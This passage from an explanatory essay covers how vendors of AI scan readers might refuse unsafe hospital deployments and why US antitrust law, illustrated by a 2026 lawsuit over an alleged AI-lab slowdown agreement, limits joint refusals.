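An entry such as "Refused on 3 March because reviewers caught 39 of 100 planted scans; will retest if the hospital doubles review time" lets a court, a regulator or the hospital check the reasoning. "Refused on safety grounds" is nearly useless for that. The condition for revisiting the decision is the easiest part to neglect, especially after a refusal, because nobody makes money by revisiting one. But models improve quickly, and a hospital shouldn't have to do without a good one because an old version failed.

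### Why vendors can't simply refuse together

A vendor could break the law by agreeing with a rival that both will refuse a buyer. A vendor worried about losing the sale might want such an agreement, because if every maker of scan readers refused to supply hospitals that allow less than five minutes per scan, those hospitals could not turn to a careless maker instead. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone can generally choose its customers, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), although a monopolist has less freedom.

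In September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs say such an agreement makes paid subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

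The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

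Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times their losses).

The case's obvious weakness is that executives who praise the same idea haven't necessarily promised each other anything, and US courts require evidence of a real commitment to a common plan. The confirmation of several weeks' joint work helps the plaintiffs more, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. Still, defending such a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins. If a smaller vendor discussed a shared refusal by email, those emails would probably be much clearer evidence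 than anything in this complaint.

Good intentions may not help either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. Another points to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". In the 1980s, for example, makers of steel conduit packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code, giving fire risk as the reason.

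Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a special exemption for AI but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. In May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, had asked the agencies for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and security. Felstead (2025) worries in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter even beneficial cooperation, such as joint testing and sharing information. By contrast, Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for such work than the debate over a waiver suggests. An exemption looks unlikely for now. Huamani reported that Senator Josh Hawley said there is "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies.

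Makers of scan readers can probably cooperate in many ways if they avoid agreeing on whom to supply, when to release a product or what to charge. They could publish the kinds of bleed their models miss, or build a shared set of test scans. Each could then set and announce its own minimum catch rate without consulting the others. If they want a common minimum, they can ask a regulator to impose one, since US law generally protects companies that petition the government together. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A rule from the regulator would solve the original problem best, because a hospital that wanted to skip the review would have no lawful supplier.
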